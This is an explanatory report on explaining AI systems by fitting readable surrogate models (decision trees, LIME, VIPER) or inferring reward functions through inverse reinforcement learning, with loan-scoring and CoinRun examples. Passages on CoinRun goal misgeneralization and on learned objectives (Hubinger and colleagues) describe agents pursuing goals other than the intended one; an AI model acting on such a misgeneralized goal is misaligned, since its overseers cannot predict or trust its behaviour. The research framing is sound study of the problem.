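# Student models and inferred reward functions as explanations of AI systems

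## Explaining a model by fitting a second one to its behaviour

Many AI systems compute their outputs using a very large set of learned numbers, and people can learn little from reading them. An analyst can instead record how the system behaves, fit a second, more readable model to the record, and offer the second model as an explanation of the first. There are two main ways to do this. Distillation trains a simple model to reproduce the system's outputs. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a goal, written as a mathematical function, that the system's behaviour would serve.

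### A loan network and a game-playing agent

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, which takes in a few dozen facts about each applicant and returns "approve" or "decline". An analyst runs several thousand old applications through the network, records its decisions, and trains a short decision tree to reproduce them. The tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions with a decision at the end of each branch. It might check only whether income is above some threshold and then whether the applicant missed a payment last year, so a loan officer can understand it at a glance. The network is the *teacher*, the model that needs explaining, and its outputs are the training targets. The tree is the *student*, also called a surrogate, mimic or proxy. *Distillation* means training a student on a teacher's outputs instead of on the true answers, which for a loan would be whether the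 borrower repaid.

Researchers have long done something close to this with real credit data. In *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2001) argued that rules extracted from a trained network could help experts explain why it made a particular decision. They compared four extraction methods on three credit-scoring data sets, and three of the methods produced very concise rules or trees that still predicted well. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that large collections of decision trees usually do better than neural networks on credit data, so a bank today would probably not choose a neural network. But nobody can read several hundred trees at once either, so the bank would have much the same problem explaining its decisions.

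The other example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents became good at getting there. Anyone watching would say that the agent wants the coin. This sort of explanation is useful because it is short and predicts what the agent will do on levels nobody has seen it play.

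Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes such descriptions precise. An agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each situation. A *reward function* gives a number to each outcome or step. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, whereas IRL infers the reward function from observed behaviour. To do this, IRL needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption that links reward to behaviour, for example that the agent maximises reward, or does so with some noise. Even then, many reward functions may fit. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as Jordan Alexander (2018) notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *Identifiability* is the question of whether any amount of data could single out one reward function.

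In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" call for the same moves on every training level, so behaviour there can't distinguish them. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, a result that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates. This can be hard to see from the raw score. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%, and the difference could plausibly come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

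IRL also applies to language models, and sometimes the reward used in training is available to check the inferred reward against. Developers often tune a model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to human judgements of the language model's answers, then train the language model to score highly on that reward model. The *base model* and the *tuned model* are the language model before and after the training whose effect the analyst wants to explain.

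### From compression to explanation

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller, not to explain them. In 2006, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil described how to pass unlabelled data through a large ensemble (many models whose predictions are pooled) and train a single modest network on the resulting scores. According to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014), the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They too wanted a model small enough to serve to many users. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the usual way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's output probabilities.

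That small network had two layers of 800 units each. It was no easier to read than the large one, and it did not need to be. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes the procedure as moving knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one, and what those words mean depends on the application. A convenient model for deployment is small and fast, while a convenient model for explanation is one a person can follow from input to output. A small model may fail that test, and so may a model of a type usually considered clear. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) points out that a deep decision tree, or a linear model with many non-zero weights, can be difficult to interpret.

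What counts as a mistake also depends on whether the student is meant to compress the teacher or explain it. Hinton and colleagues found it helpful to train the student partly on the true labels, so that where it failed to match the teacher's output it erred towards the right answer. This is useful for compression but a defect in an explanation, because a student that corrects the teacher's errors hides what an analyst may be looking for.

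Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used the technique for explanation. Their network classified 99.21% of test digits correctly. A decision tree trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45%, and one trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions reached 96.76%, so the readable model was about two and a half points less accurate than the network. They proposed using the tree in place of the network, in which case its branches are the reasons for the decisions. If the network still makes the decisions, the branches are only a hypothesis about the network, and Frosst and Hinton give reason to doubt it by saying that the tree works "in a completely different way".

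### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

*Accuracy* is how often a model's output matches the true answer. *Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the student's output matches the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation correctly describes how the teacher reaches its output, as well as what it outputs. A student can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

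In the bank example, the network could have learned to decide only by postcode, approving applicants from some districts and declining the rest. If richer people mostly live in the approved districts, a student that uses only income will imitate the network well. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 ordinary applicants and 1,000 from a region where income and postcode are unrelated.

| Teacher (postcode) | Student (income) | Ordinary applicants | Other region |
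| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| approve | approve | 570 | 250 |
| approve | decline | 20 | 250 |
| decline | approve | 30 | 250 |
| decline | decline | 380 | 250 |
| **Fidelity** | | **95%** | **50%** |

The two features agree for 950 of the 1,000 ordinary applicants, so the student has 95% fidelity, but the reason it gives is wrong for all 1,000. A declined applicant who reads "income too low" and finds a better-paid job will still be declined. In the other region, the features agree only half the time, and fidelity falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. Both models are the same in the two columns, so the drop is due only to the change in applicants.

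A student's accuracy is separate from how closely it matches its teacher. Suppose the network's verdict is right for 800 of the ordinary applicants and the student disagrees with it on 50. There are only two possible verdicts, so exactly one of the models is right in each of those 50 cases, and the student could be right for between 750 and 850 applicants. It might predict repayment better than the network while misdescribing the network. Conversely, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found students that closely matched a neural network's predictions but, in several cases, did worse at the task than plain linear models trained directly on the data.

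Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, give fidelity a formal definition. For a student S and a teacher T it is

fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(S(x), T(x))],

where E is an average over inputs x from the data distribution and ℓ is a loss, for example 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match. They also prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. The loan example shows how: had income and postcode agreed for all 1,000 applicants, the student would have scored 100% for the same wrong reason.

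A fidelity figure is an average over particular inputs, so it means little unless those inputs are specified. A *global student* imitates the teacher on all inputs, while a *local student* imitates it only near one chosen input, such as a single declined application, and can therefore be simpler. A local student's fidelity also depends on what counts as "near". Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local students to a small network around 50 borderline inputs and measured the average squared gap between the two models' probabilities. The gap was 0.0536 over the whole sampled neighbourhood but about twice as large, 0.1094, close to the inputs being explained, where accuracy mattered most.

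Faithfulness is harder to define and assess. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. They also point out that much of the research assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption the income student contradicts.

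A well-known example involves COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history in the data. If so, a student model could match the scores fairly well by using a feature that COMPAS doesn't use. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

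Terminology varies between papers, so readers have to check what each one measured. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, classifies the plain comparison of student and teacher outputs under "Output Faithfulness", which this report calls fidelity.

### Three questions to ask of any second model

The same questions apply to a decision tree and to an inferred reward function:

1. Does the second model agree with the original on familiar inputs, the kind used to fit it?
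2. Does it agree on unfamiliar inputs? The usual phrase for these is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those on which a model or an explanation was fitted.
3. Does it reach its answers in the same way?

It is easy to measure how often two models agree on familiar inputs by running both on held-out applications and counting the matches. Testing agreement on unfamiliar inputs is harder because someone has to think of the right ones to try. The income student seems accurate until an analyst tests it on well-paid people in declined districts. Similarly, the description of the CoinRun agent as coin-seeking seemed accurate until someone moved the coin.

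Two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, so high fidelity does not establish that a student works the same way as the network it imitates. Low fidelity can still rule out an explanation, because a mismatch shows that the two compute different functions. "The same way" also has to mean something looser than identical wiring, or no readable student would qualify. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want a graded measure, perhaps one that varies by task or by region of the input space. In the bank's case, "why" questions mostly concern which facts the network uses and how it combines them, and a tree could get that right without resembling a network.

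The gap between behaviour and mechanism is, if anything, wider for reward functions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective that perfect IRL would recover from the objective, if there is one, that a system uses internally to choose between options. A bottle cap behaves as though it were maximising the goal of acting like a bottle cap, but it contains no goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues gave the agent an end wall that it could pass through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall" as a description of its actions. Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, which fits "move to the wall".

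### What people hope to gain

Decision trees are widely used as global students because they are easy to read, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes. But if a reader takes the tree as an account of the network's reasons, its value depends on whether the tree reaches its outputs in the same way the network does.

Predicting what the system will do next is less demanding, because it requires only a second model that agrees with the system on future inputs. Success is measured by *simulatability*, which is how well a person, or a stand-in model, can predict the system's outputs after seeing the explanation. Reward functions look especially promising for this purpose. Ng and Russell, who set out the IRL problem in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). A correct account of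 an agent's goal still applies on a new level, where a list of its moves on old levels is little help.

A simple student can also be checked formally. *ReasonX* (2026) uses a few lines of code to fit a decision tree of depth three to a neural network's predicted labels, and the user can then run logical queries on the tree. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, so a program can check them all and prove, for example, that no applicant loses an approval by earning more. The proof carries over to the network only if the tree and the network agree on every input the property covers, which 95% agreement does not guarantee. For example, one could prove that the income student never uses postcode, even though the network uses only postcode.

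Finally, a second model allows an audit without access to the internals. Burger's measure of fidelity, for instance, needs only the teacher's predictions, so an outsider who can submit inputs and read the answers can compute it even when the company keeps the model secret. Such methods are also useful to banks, which must tell declined applicants which characteristics of their credit record account for the score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) discusses how Regulation B, the US rule that governs these notices, lets a bank select the reasons by comparing the applicant with others, and how the leading reason can change with the comparison group. But an auditor who relied on the income student would not see postcode among its inputs, and might well clear a bank that was rejecting people by neighbourhood.

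## How an explanatory student is trained

The analyst who fitted a short tree to the bank's network had to choose which applications to run through it, what to record as its output, what kind of model to fit, and how heavily to count each mismatch. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that methods for building local students mostly follow one recipe and differ mainly in how they sample inputs and weight them. Global students fit the same pattern. In symbols, the analyst looks for the student S that minimises

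Σ w(x) · ℓ(S(x), T(x)) + Ω(S).

The sum runs over the chosen inputs x, and ℓ is again the loss for a mismatch between student and teacher. The weight w(x) sets how much each input counts, and Ω(S) penalizes the student's complexity, such as the number of leaves in a tree.

The choice of inputs strongly affects what the student learns. Among the bank's ordinary applicants, income and postcode point to the same decision 95% of the time, so a tree fitted to old applications could use either. If the analyst instead invents applicants and draws their incomes and postcodes independently, income stops predicting the network's decision, and a tree that can split on postcode will do so. However, some invented applicants will resemble nobody who would ever apply, and the tree may use branches to describe what the network does with them.

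The student also depends on which outputs the analyst records. If she keeps only "approve" or "decline", an applicant whom the network scored at 51% looks the same as one it scored at 99%. The kind of model used as the student determines what form the explanation takes. A decision tree, for instance, can express thresholds but needs many of them to approximate a smooth curve.

### TREPAN: a tree grown by querying the network

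*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an early algorithm of this kind. Ordinary tree learners divide the training examples at every split, so the splits near the bottom are based on very few examples. A trained network removes this problem because it can label any number of newly generated inputs.

TREPAN first replaces the true label of each training example with the network's prediction. It then grows the tree one node at a time, always at the leaf where growth could raise fidelity most. It scores each leaf n by

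reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that end up at n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04. TREPAN would leave it for later if another leaf received only 10% of inputs but matched the network on just half of them, for a score of 0.05. Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next, which is fine for a tree that grows to full size but wasteful if something cuts it short.

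To choose a split, TREPAN considers at least 1,000 inputs. It uses the training examples that reach the leaf and generates the rest, drawing each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root. One of the data sets had only 303 heart patients, so most of the inputs used to choose even the first split were generated. Because TREPAN draws the features separately, it would break the link between income and postcode in the bank's data and have a good chance of finding the postcode rule.

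An *m-of-n* split combines n conditions and is satisfied when at least m of them hold, for example at least two of "high income", "no missed payment" and "owns a home". A tree that tests one condition per node needs several nodes to express the same rule. To build such a split, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and repeatedly tries adding another, either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

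Two rules limit the tree's growth. A node becomes a permanent leaf once it is highly probable that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same label. In the experiments, this meant at most a 5% chance that the most common label covered less than 95% of the inputs at that node. Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 internal nodes, the size of a full tree of depth four, because a close description of some networks might need a very large tree.

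They tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they trained trees on the true labels with C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
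| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement probably comes from the network, which supplies far more labelled examples, and its labels are probably less noisy than real diagnoses. The m-of-n splits are probably not the reason, since ID2-of-3, another learner that uses them, did about as badly as C4.5 when it trained on the true labels. The improvement helps someone who wants an accurate, readable model, but it is irrelevant to whether the tree explains the network.

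The trees were also 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the networks, so 15 splits could not capture everything useful the networks had learned. The promoter tree was right on 87.6% of test examples but matched the network on only 85.7%. Because there are only two classes, these figures imply that only the network was right on about 8.7% of examples and only the tree on about 5.6%. In that 5.6%, the tree gives good reasons for a prediction the network did not make.

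TREPAN produced short trees. On protein coding, they had 10 internal nodes on average, while C4.5's had 155. An m-of-n node takes longer to read because it can test several conditions, but even counting every condition separately, TREPAN used 36 and C4.5 used 155.

### One curve per feature

A tree gives its reader a path of conditions, whereas an *additive* student gives one curve for each feature. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted students of the form

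S(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

to neural networks. Here h₀ is a constant, and each hᵢ is a flexible curve that shows how much feature i adds to the output at each of its values. Tan and colleagues chose the curves to minimise the average squared gap between S(x) and the network's raw score.

Curves make it easy to check the direction of an effect, which matters in lending because regulators expect some features always to move a score in the same direction. On a public credit data set, Tan and colleagues checked 16 features with an expected direction. The student's curves matched the expected direction for all but one, the time since an applicant's most recent account opened. They then tested the teacher network directly by setting this feature to a range of values for every applicant, and confirmed that the output moved in the wrong direction for 70% of them. Using a student to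 find a possible fault and then testing the teacher for it is a sensible approach.

They also checked that the student's curves follow the network and not just the data. They trained a large and a small network on the same invented function. The small network learned it poorly, with a typical error of 0.48 against 0.14 for the large one, and its student's curves missed the same details. In another test, they added 1 to the recorded number of bicycle rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65. After they retrained the network, the student's humidity curve showed a matching bump.

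This form cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the network's output includes the term x₁x₂, where x₁ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. For any fixed x₂ the term averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the best curve for x₂, even though x₂ may strongly affect the output for a particular input. When Tan and colleagues added this term to their function, the curve for x₂ stayed the same. Other interactions changed the shapes of the curves, and the typical gap between student and teacher rose from under 0.1 to 0.35. An analyst can add terms for pairs of features, but each term is a surface instead of a curve, and 20 features have 190 pairs.

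### Equations and logic circuits

A student can also be a formula, which is more compact still. *Symbolic regression* searches for a formula, built from simple operations such as addition and division, that fits a set of points. A common method keeps a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones. The analyst can run this search on the teacher's outputs, but the resulting formulas are often poor. *Teaching the Teacher* (Dhar, Fong and Motani, 2026) attributes this to the teachers, finding that ordinary networks learn "spiky" functions, whose output changes too sharply between nearby inputs for a short formula to fit.

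Their remedy is to train a smoother teacher, by minimising

prediction error + λ · E[‖∂T/∂x‖²],

where ∂T/∂x collects the slopes of the network's output with respect to each input, E is an average over the training inputs, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. They measured the students' accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the mean. The formulas improved on all 20 data sets, by 0.053 on average. That is a consistent gain but a small one, and 14 of the 20 improved formulas still had an R² below 0.5.

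Smoothing also changes the model being explained. On California house prices, the ordinary network reached an R² of 0.771, and one trained with λ = 0.3 reached 0.559. A company that already uses the first network would learn little about it from a formula fitted to the second. The method makes more sense for someone who has not yet chosen a network, though that person might do better to use the formula instead.

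*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) trains a student made of logic gates. The student turns each measurement into yes-or-no conditions, combines them through gates such as AND and OR, and counts votes for each class. In the paper's worked example, a patient's blood tests produced eight votes for hepatitis and seven for good health, and a reader can trace the eight votes back to thresholds on three enzyme levels.

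Suh and Jha train this student on a mixture of two losses:

α × (mismatch with the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (error on the true labels).

On a liver-disease data set, the best version raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.9%, the largest gain among 20 data sets. On two other data sets, the best student was more accurate than its teacher. This accuracy is useful to Suh and Jha because they want to replace the teacher. But they don't measure fidelity, so the eight votes explain the logic network's diagnosis and may not explain the teacher's.

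### LIME: a student for one prediction

A declined applicant does not need an account of the whole network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a new local student for each prediction that someone wants explained. For an input x, LIME looks for the student S that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (T(z) − S(z′))² + Ω(S).

Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ describes that copy in simplified form as a list of ones and zeros. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and σ sets how quickly.

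One of the LIME paper's examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". To explain how the classifier labeled a post, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs each altered copy through the classifier, and records the resulting probability. It then fits a linear model whose inputs are 1 for each word still present and 0 for each word deleted, giving more weight to copies with fewer deletions. The complexity term Ω(S) is infinite for any student that uses more than K words, so the explanation is a list of at most K words with a weight for each. Finding the best K words exactly is too slow, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares.

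The classifier had learned a quirk of its data set that would be useless on other data, although its 94% accuracy on held-out posts made it look trustworthy. One explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

There is some evidence that LIME picks out the right features. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered over 90% of them. But those classifiers were simple enough to understand without LIME, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Ribeiro and colleagues also name cases LIME cannot handle. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain the label, because the tone is spread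 across the whole image. And if the teacher's output is highly nonlinear even close to x, no linear student will fit it.

The size of the neighbourhood is harder to choose, because often no size is obviously right. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted linear students to a small network around a single input, using neighbourhoods of different sizes. As the neighbourhood grew, the coefficient of one feature changed from negative to positive. In the bank's case, a setting the applicant never sees could determine whether she is told that a fact counted for or against her. The random choice of altered copies adds more variation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

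### Size, fidelity and coverage

Every student in this section faces a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. A small student is easy to read but cannot match a complicated teacher on every input, and one that does match it may be too large to read. Poyiadzi and colleagues add a third quantity, *coverage*, which is the size of the region the student is meant to describe. Local students are one way to ease the trade-off, because shrinking the region allows higher fidelity or a simpler student. However, an analyst can learn little about the next applicant from a student that describes only one.

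Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, fit several hundred local students, then keep a handful that together match the teacher on as many inputs as possible. They select the handful greedily, adding at each step the student that most improves coverage or fidelity, and show that this achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with a set of that size. On many of their data sets, five students matched the teacher about as closely as the full set of 500, and adding more helped little. To use the five on a new input, the analyst finds the most similar training example and applies the student assigned to it.

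A few local explanations are enough for a summary because neighbouring inputs often have nearly interchangeable explanations. For the same reason, the local explanation of a single decision is often one of many that fit about equally well, and a person who sees only one of them has no way to tell that there are others.

### Trees extracted from game-playing agents

A policy can also be a teacher, with situations as inputs and actions as outputs. But a student's mistakes change which situations it meets, so a tree trained only on the teacher's games has no examples of the positions that follow a mistake. To address this, an algorithm called DAGGER lets the student play and labels every situation it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. It then adds these examples to the data and trains the student again.

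Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on DAGGER to make an algorithm called VIPER, which gives some situations more weight than others. For much of a game of Pong, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves, but when the ball is about to arrive, the wrong move loses the point. VIPER therefore weights each situation s by

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

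V(s) is the teacher's expected future reward from state s. Q(s, a) is its expected reward if it first takes action a and then returns to its usual policy. The weight is therefore the expected reward the teacher would lose by taking the worst available action. In states where the choice of action barely affects reward, the weight is near zero, and the tree learner gains almost nothing by adding nodes for them.

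Bastani and colleagues use what amounts to a corridor to show why a plain count of disagreements between student and teacher can mislead. An agent earns a large reward if it walks left and steps down through a door just before the end, and a slightly smaller one if it walks all the way to the right. The teacher takes the door. One student always walks left, so it agrees with the teacher at every step except at the door, which it walks past, and it earns nothing. Another student always walks right, disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, and earns nearly the full reward. Counting disagreements ranks the first student higher, even though it loses far more reward.

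Lost reward is the right measure for someone who wants to run the tree in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues did, but it is less suitable for explanation. The student that walks to the right scores almost perfectly on this measure, yet anyone who used it to explain the teacher would be wrong about where the teacher was heading.

VIPER's trees were much smaller than DAGGER's. On Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, and DAGGER needed one with 7,967. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20.

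Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a program can verify them. Each path through a tree is a set of simple inequalities, so a solver can check infinitely many situations at once. For each of five situations in Atari Pong, they computed in under three seconds how far the inputs could shift before the tree's action changed. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the situations and had not finished the other after an hour.

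Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a tree would never lose a simplified Pong, in which the opponent is a wall. The network had a perfect score over 50 games, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. But the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle wavered and could miss the ball. They fixed this by adding one node, then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, given a minimum ball speed. The network did not have this flaw, but they point out that they have no way of knowing whether it has others, so the proof is useful only to someone who runs the tree.

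A tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through a deep VIPER tree themselves, even though the rules behind any single action can always be listed. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. Trees are still the usual choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 34 works that fit a readable student to an agent's policy, and half of them use decision trees. Some shrink the tree by testing a weighted sum of several features at each node, but this makes each node harder to read.

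*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) represents the student as a short list of logical rules. The method starts from a record of what the agent did in each situation and needs no further queries to the agent. The analyst supplies a vocabulary of conditions, such as "another car is crossing" or "the car ahead is closer than some distance", and a search program looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the recorded actions. In one example, the agent drives a car through a junction and can speed up, slow down or hold its speed. According to the resulting rules, the car's speed depends mainly on its distance from crossing vehicles, and it speeds up only when nothing is in the way.

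A measure called the *activation rate* scores the rules separately for each action. It is the share of the times the agent took that action in which the rules also produce it. Separate scores can show that the rules describe braking well but accelerating badly, which would not show in a single fidelity figure. The measure does not count false alarms, so a rule that produced "speed up" in every situation would score 100% for that action.

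These rules are about as easy to read as a student can be, but they depend heavily on the conditions the analyst supplies. The driving agent receives the position, speed and heading of up to fifteen vehicles, while the conditions that Veronese and colleagues supplied all concern position. If the agent brakes for fast cars, no rule built from these conditions can express that, and the search will instead select the condition on position that best coincides with speed in the recorded drives.

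## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

A decision tree extracted from a game-playing agent lists what the agent does in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best ones to take. A reward affects behaviour only through the consequences of actions, so the analyst needs a description of the agent's surroundings as well as a record of its choices.

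### States, actions and returns

The standard description is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of *states* (the situations an agent can be in), *actions*, a reward function, and *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

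r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

A corridor of three cells is a tiny version of CoinRun. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It earns 1 for every step it spends in the right-hand cell and nothing elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. An agent that always steps right has an expected return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the right-hand cell, 9 from the middle and 8.1 from the left. If it stepped left once from the middle and then always stepped right, it would get 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 instead of 9, so stepping right is better. The 9 and 7.29 are Q-values, the quantities VIPER used to weight situations.

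In 2000, Ng and Russell posed the problem in reverse in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: given the behaviour, find the reward. They worked out exactly which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. As The Gradient sets out, if a₁ stands for the action the policy takes in each state, the policy is optimal if and only if every other action a satisfies

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

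R lists the reward of each state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state under the observed policy. In the corridor, these returns are 8.1, 9 and 10. So the condition requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

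Ng and Russell remarked that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. The condition also explains this, because the left-hand side is then always zero. There are always less trivial alternatives too, as *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that a policy optimal for one reward function is optimal for infinitely many.

The analyst also has to supply the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and usually assumes that the agent acts on the correct probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong assumption. An agent that never crosses a bridge may get no reward from the far side, or it may expect the bridge to collapse because it always did in the levels the agent trained on. If the analyst assumes that the agent's expectations are correct, she will explain its behaviour entirely by the reward.

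Economists have worked on almost the same problem for decades, and an example from their work shows why someone would infer a reward instead of just imitating the policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily at a nearly constant rate, so past sales are little help in predicting the effect of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how economists used Danish car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate what they value, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. A decision tree fitted to the old purchases could not do that, because it would have no examples of choices under a low tax.

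### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell's way of choosing among the many reward functions that fit was to prefer the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives most clearly. For a policy π, they maximise

Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|.

Both sums run over the states, and the maximum is over the actions the policy does not take. The difference in brackets is the *margin*, the return the agent would lose by taking the next-best action. Doubling every reward would double every margin, so Ng and Russell also limit the size of each reward. The penalty λ favours reward functions that are zero in most states. Linear programming, a fast standard method, solves the problem.

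In the corridor, with each reward limited to between −1 and 1, the solution depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent steps right every time in all three rows. With λ = 1, it appears to be escaping two unpleasant cells as well as heading for a good one. With λ = 2, only the right-hand cell matters, and with λ = 4, the agent has no goal. Most people would probably pick the middle row because it is short and still accounts for the behaviour, but that choice comes from a preference about explanations, not from observing the agent.

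In larger problems, the analyst cannot list a reward for every state and usually has recordings of the agent instead of its full policy. Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s),

where a feature φᵢ might be a car's average speed. Their algorithm starts with a random policy as a rival and chooses the weights under which the recorded behaviour beats it by the most. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the set of rivals, and repeats. This is expensive, because every round means training another agent.

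*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that an algorithm can get close to an expert's performance "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the return is the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals. A policy that matches the expert's totals therefore earns the same return as the expert under any weights, including the unknown true ones. This is enough for a task such as flying a helicopter, but it also means that successful imitation is poor evidence that the inferred reward is right, which matters when the reward is meant to explain the behaviour.

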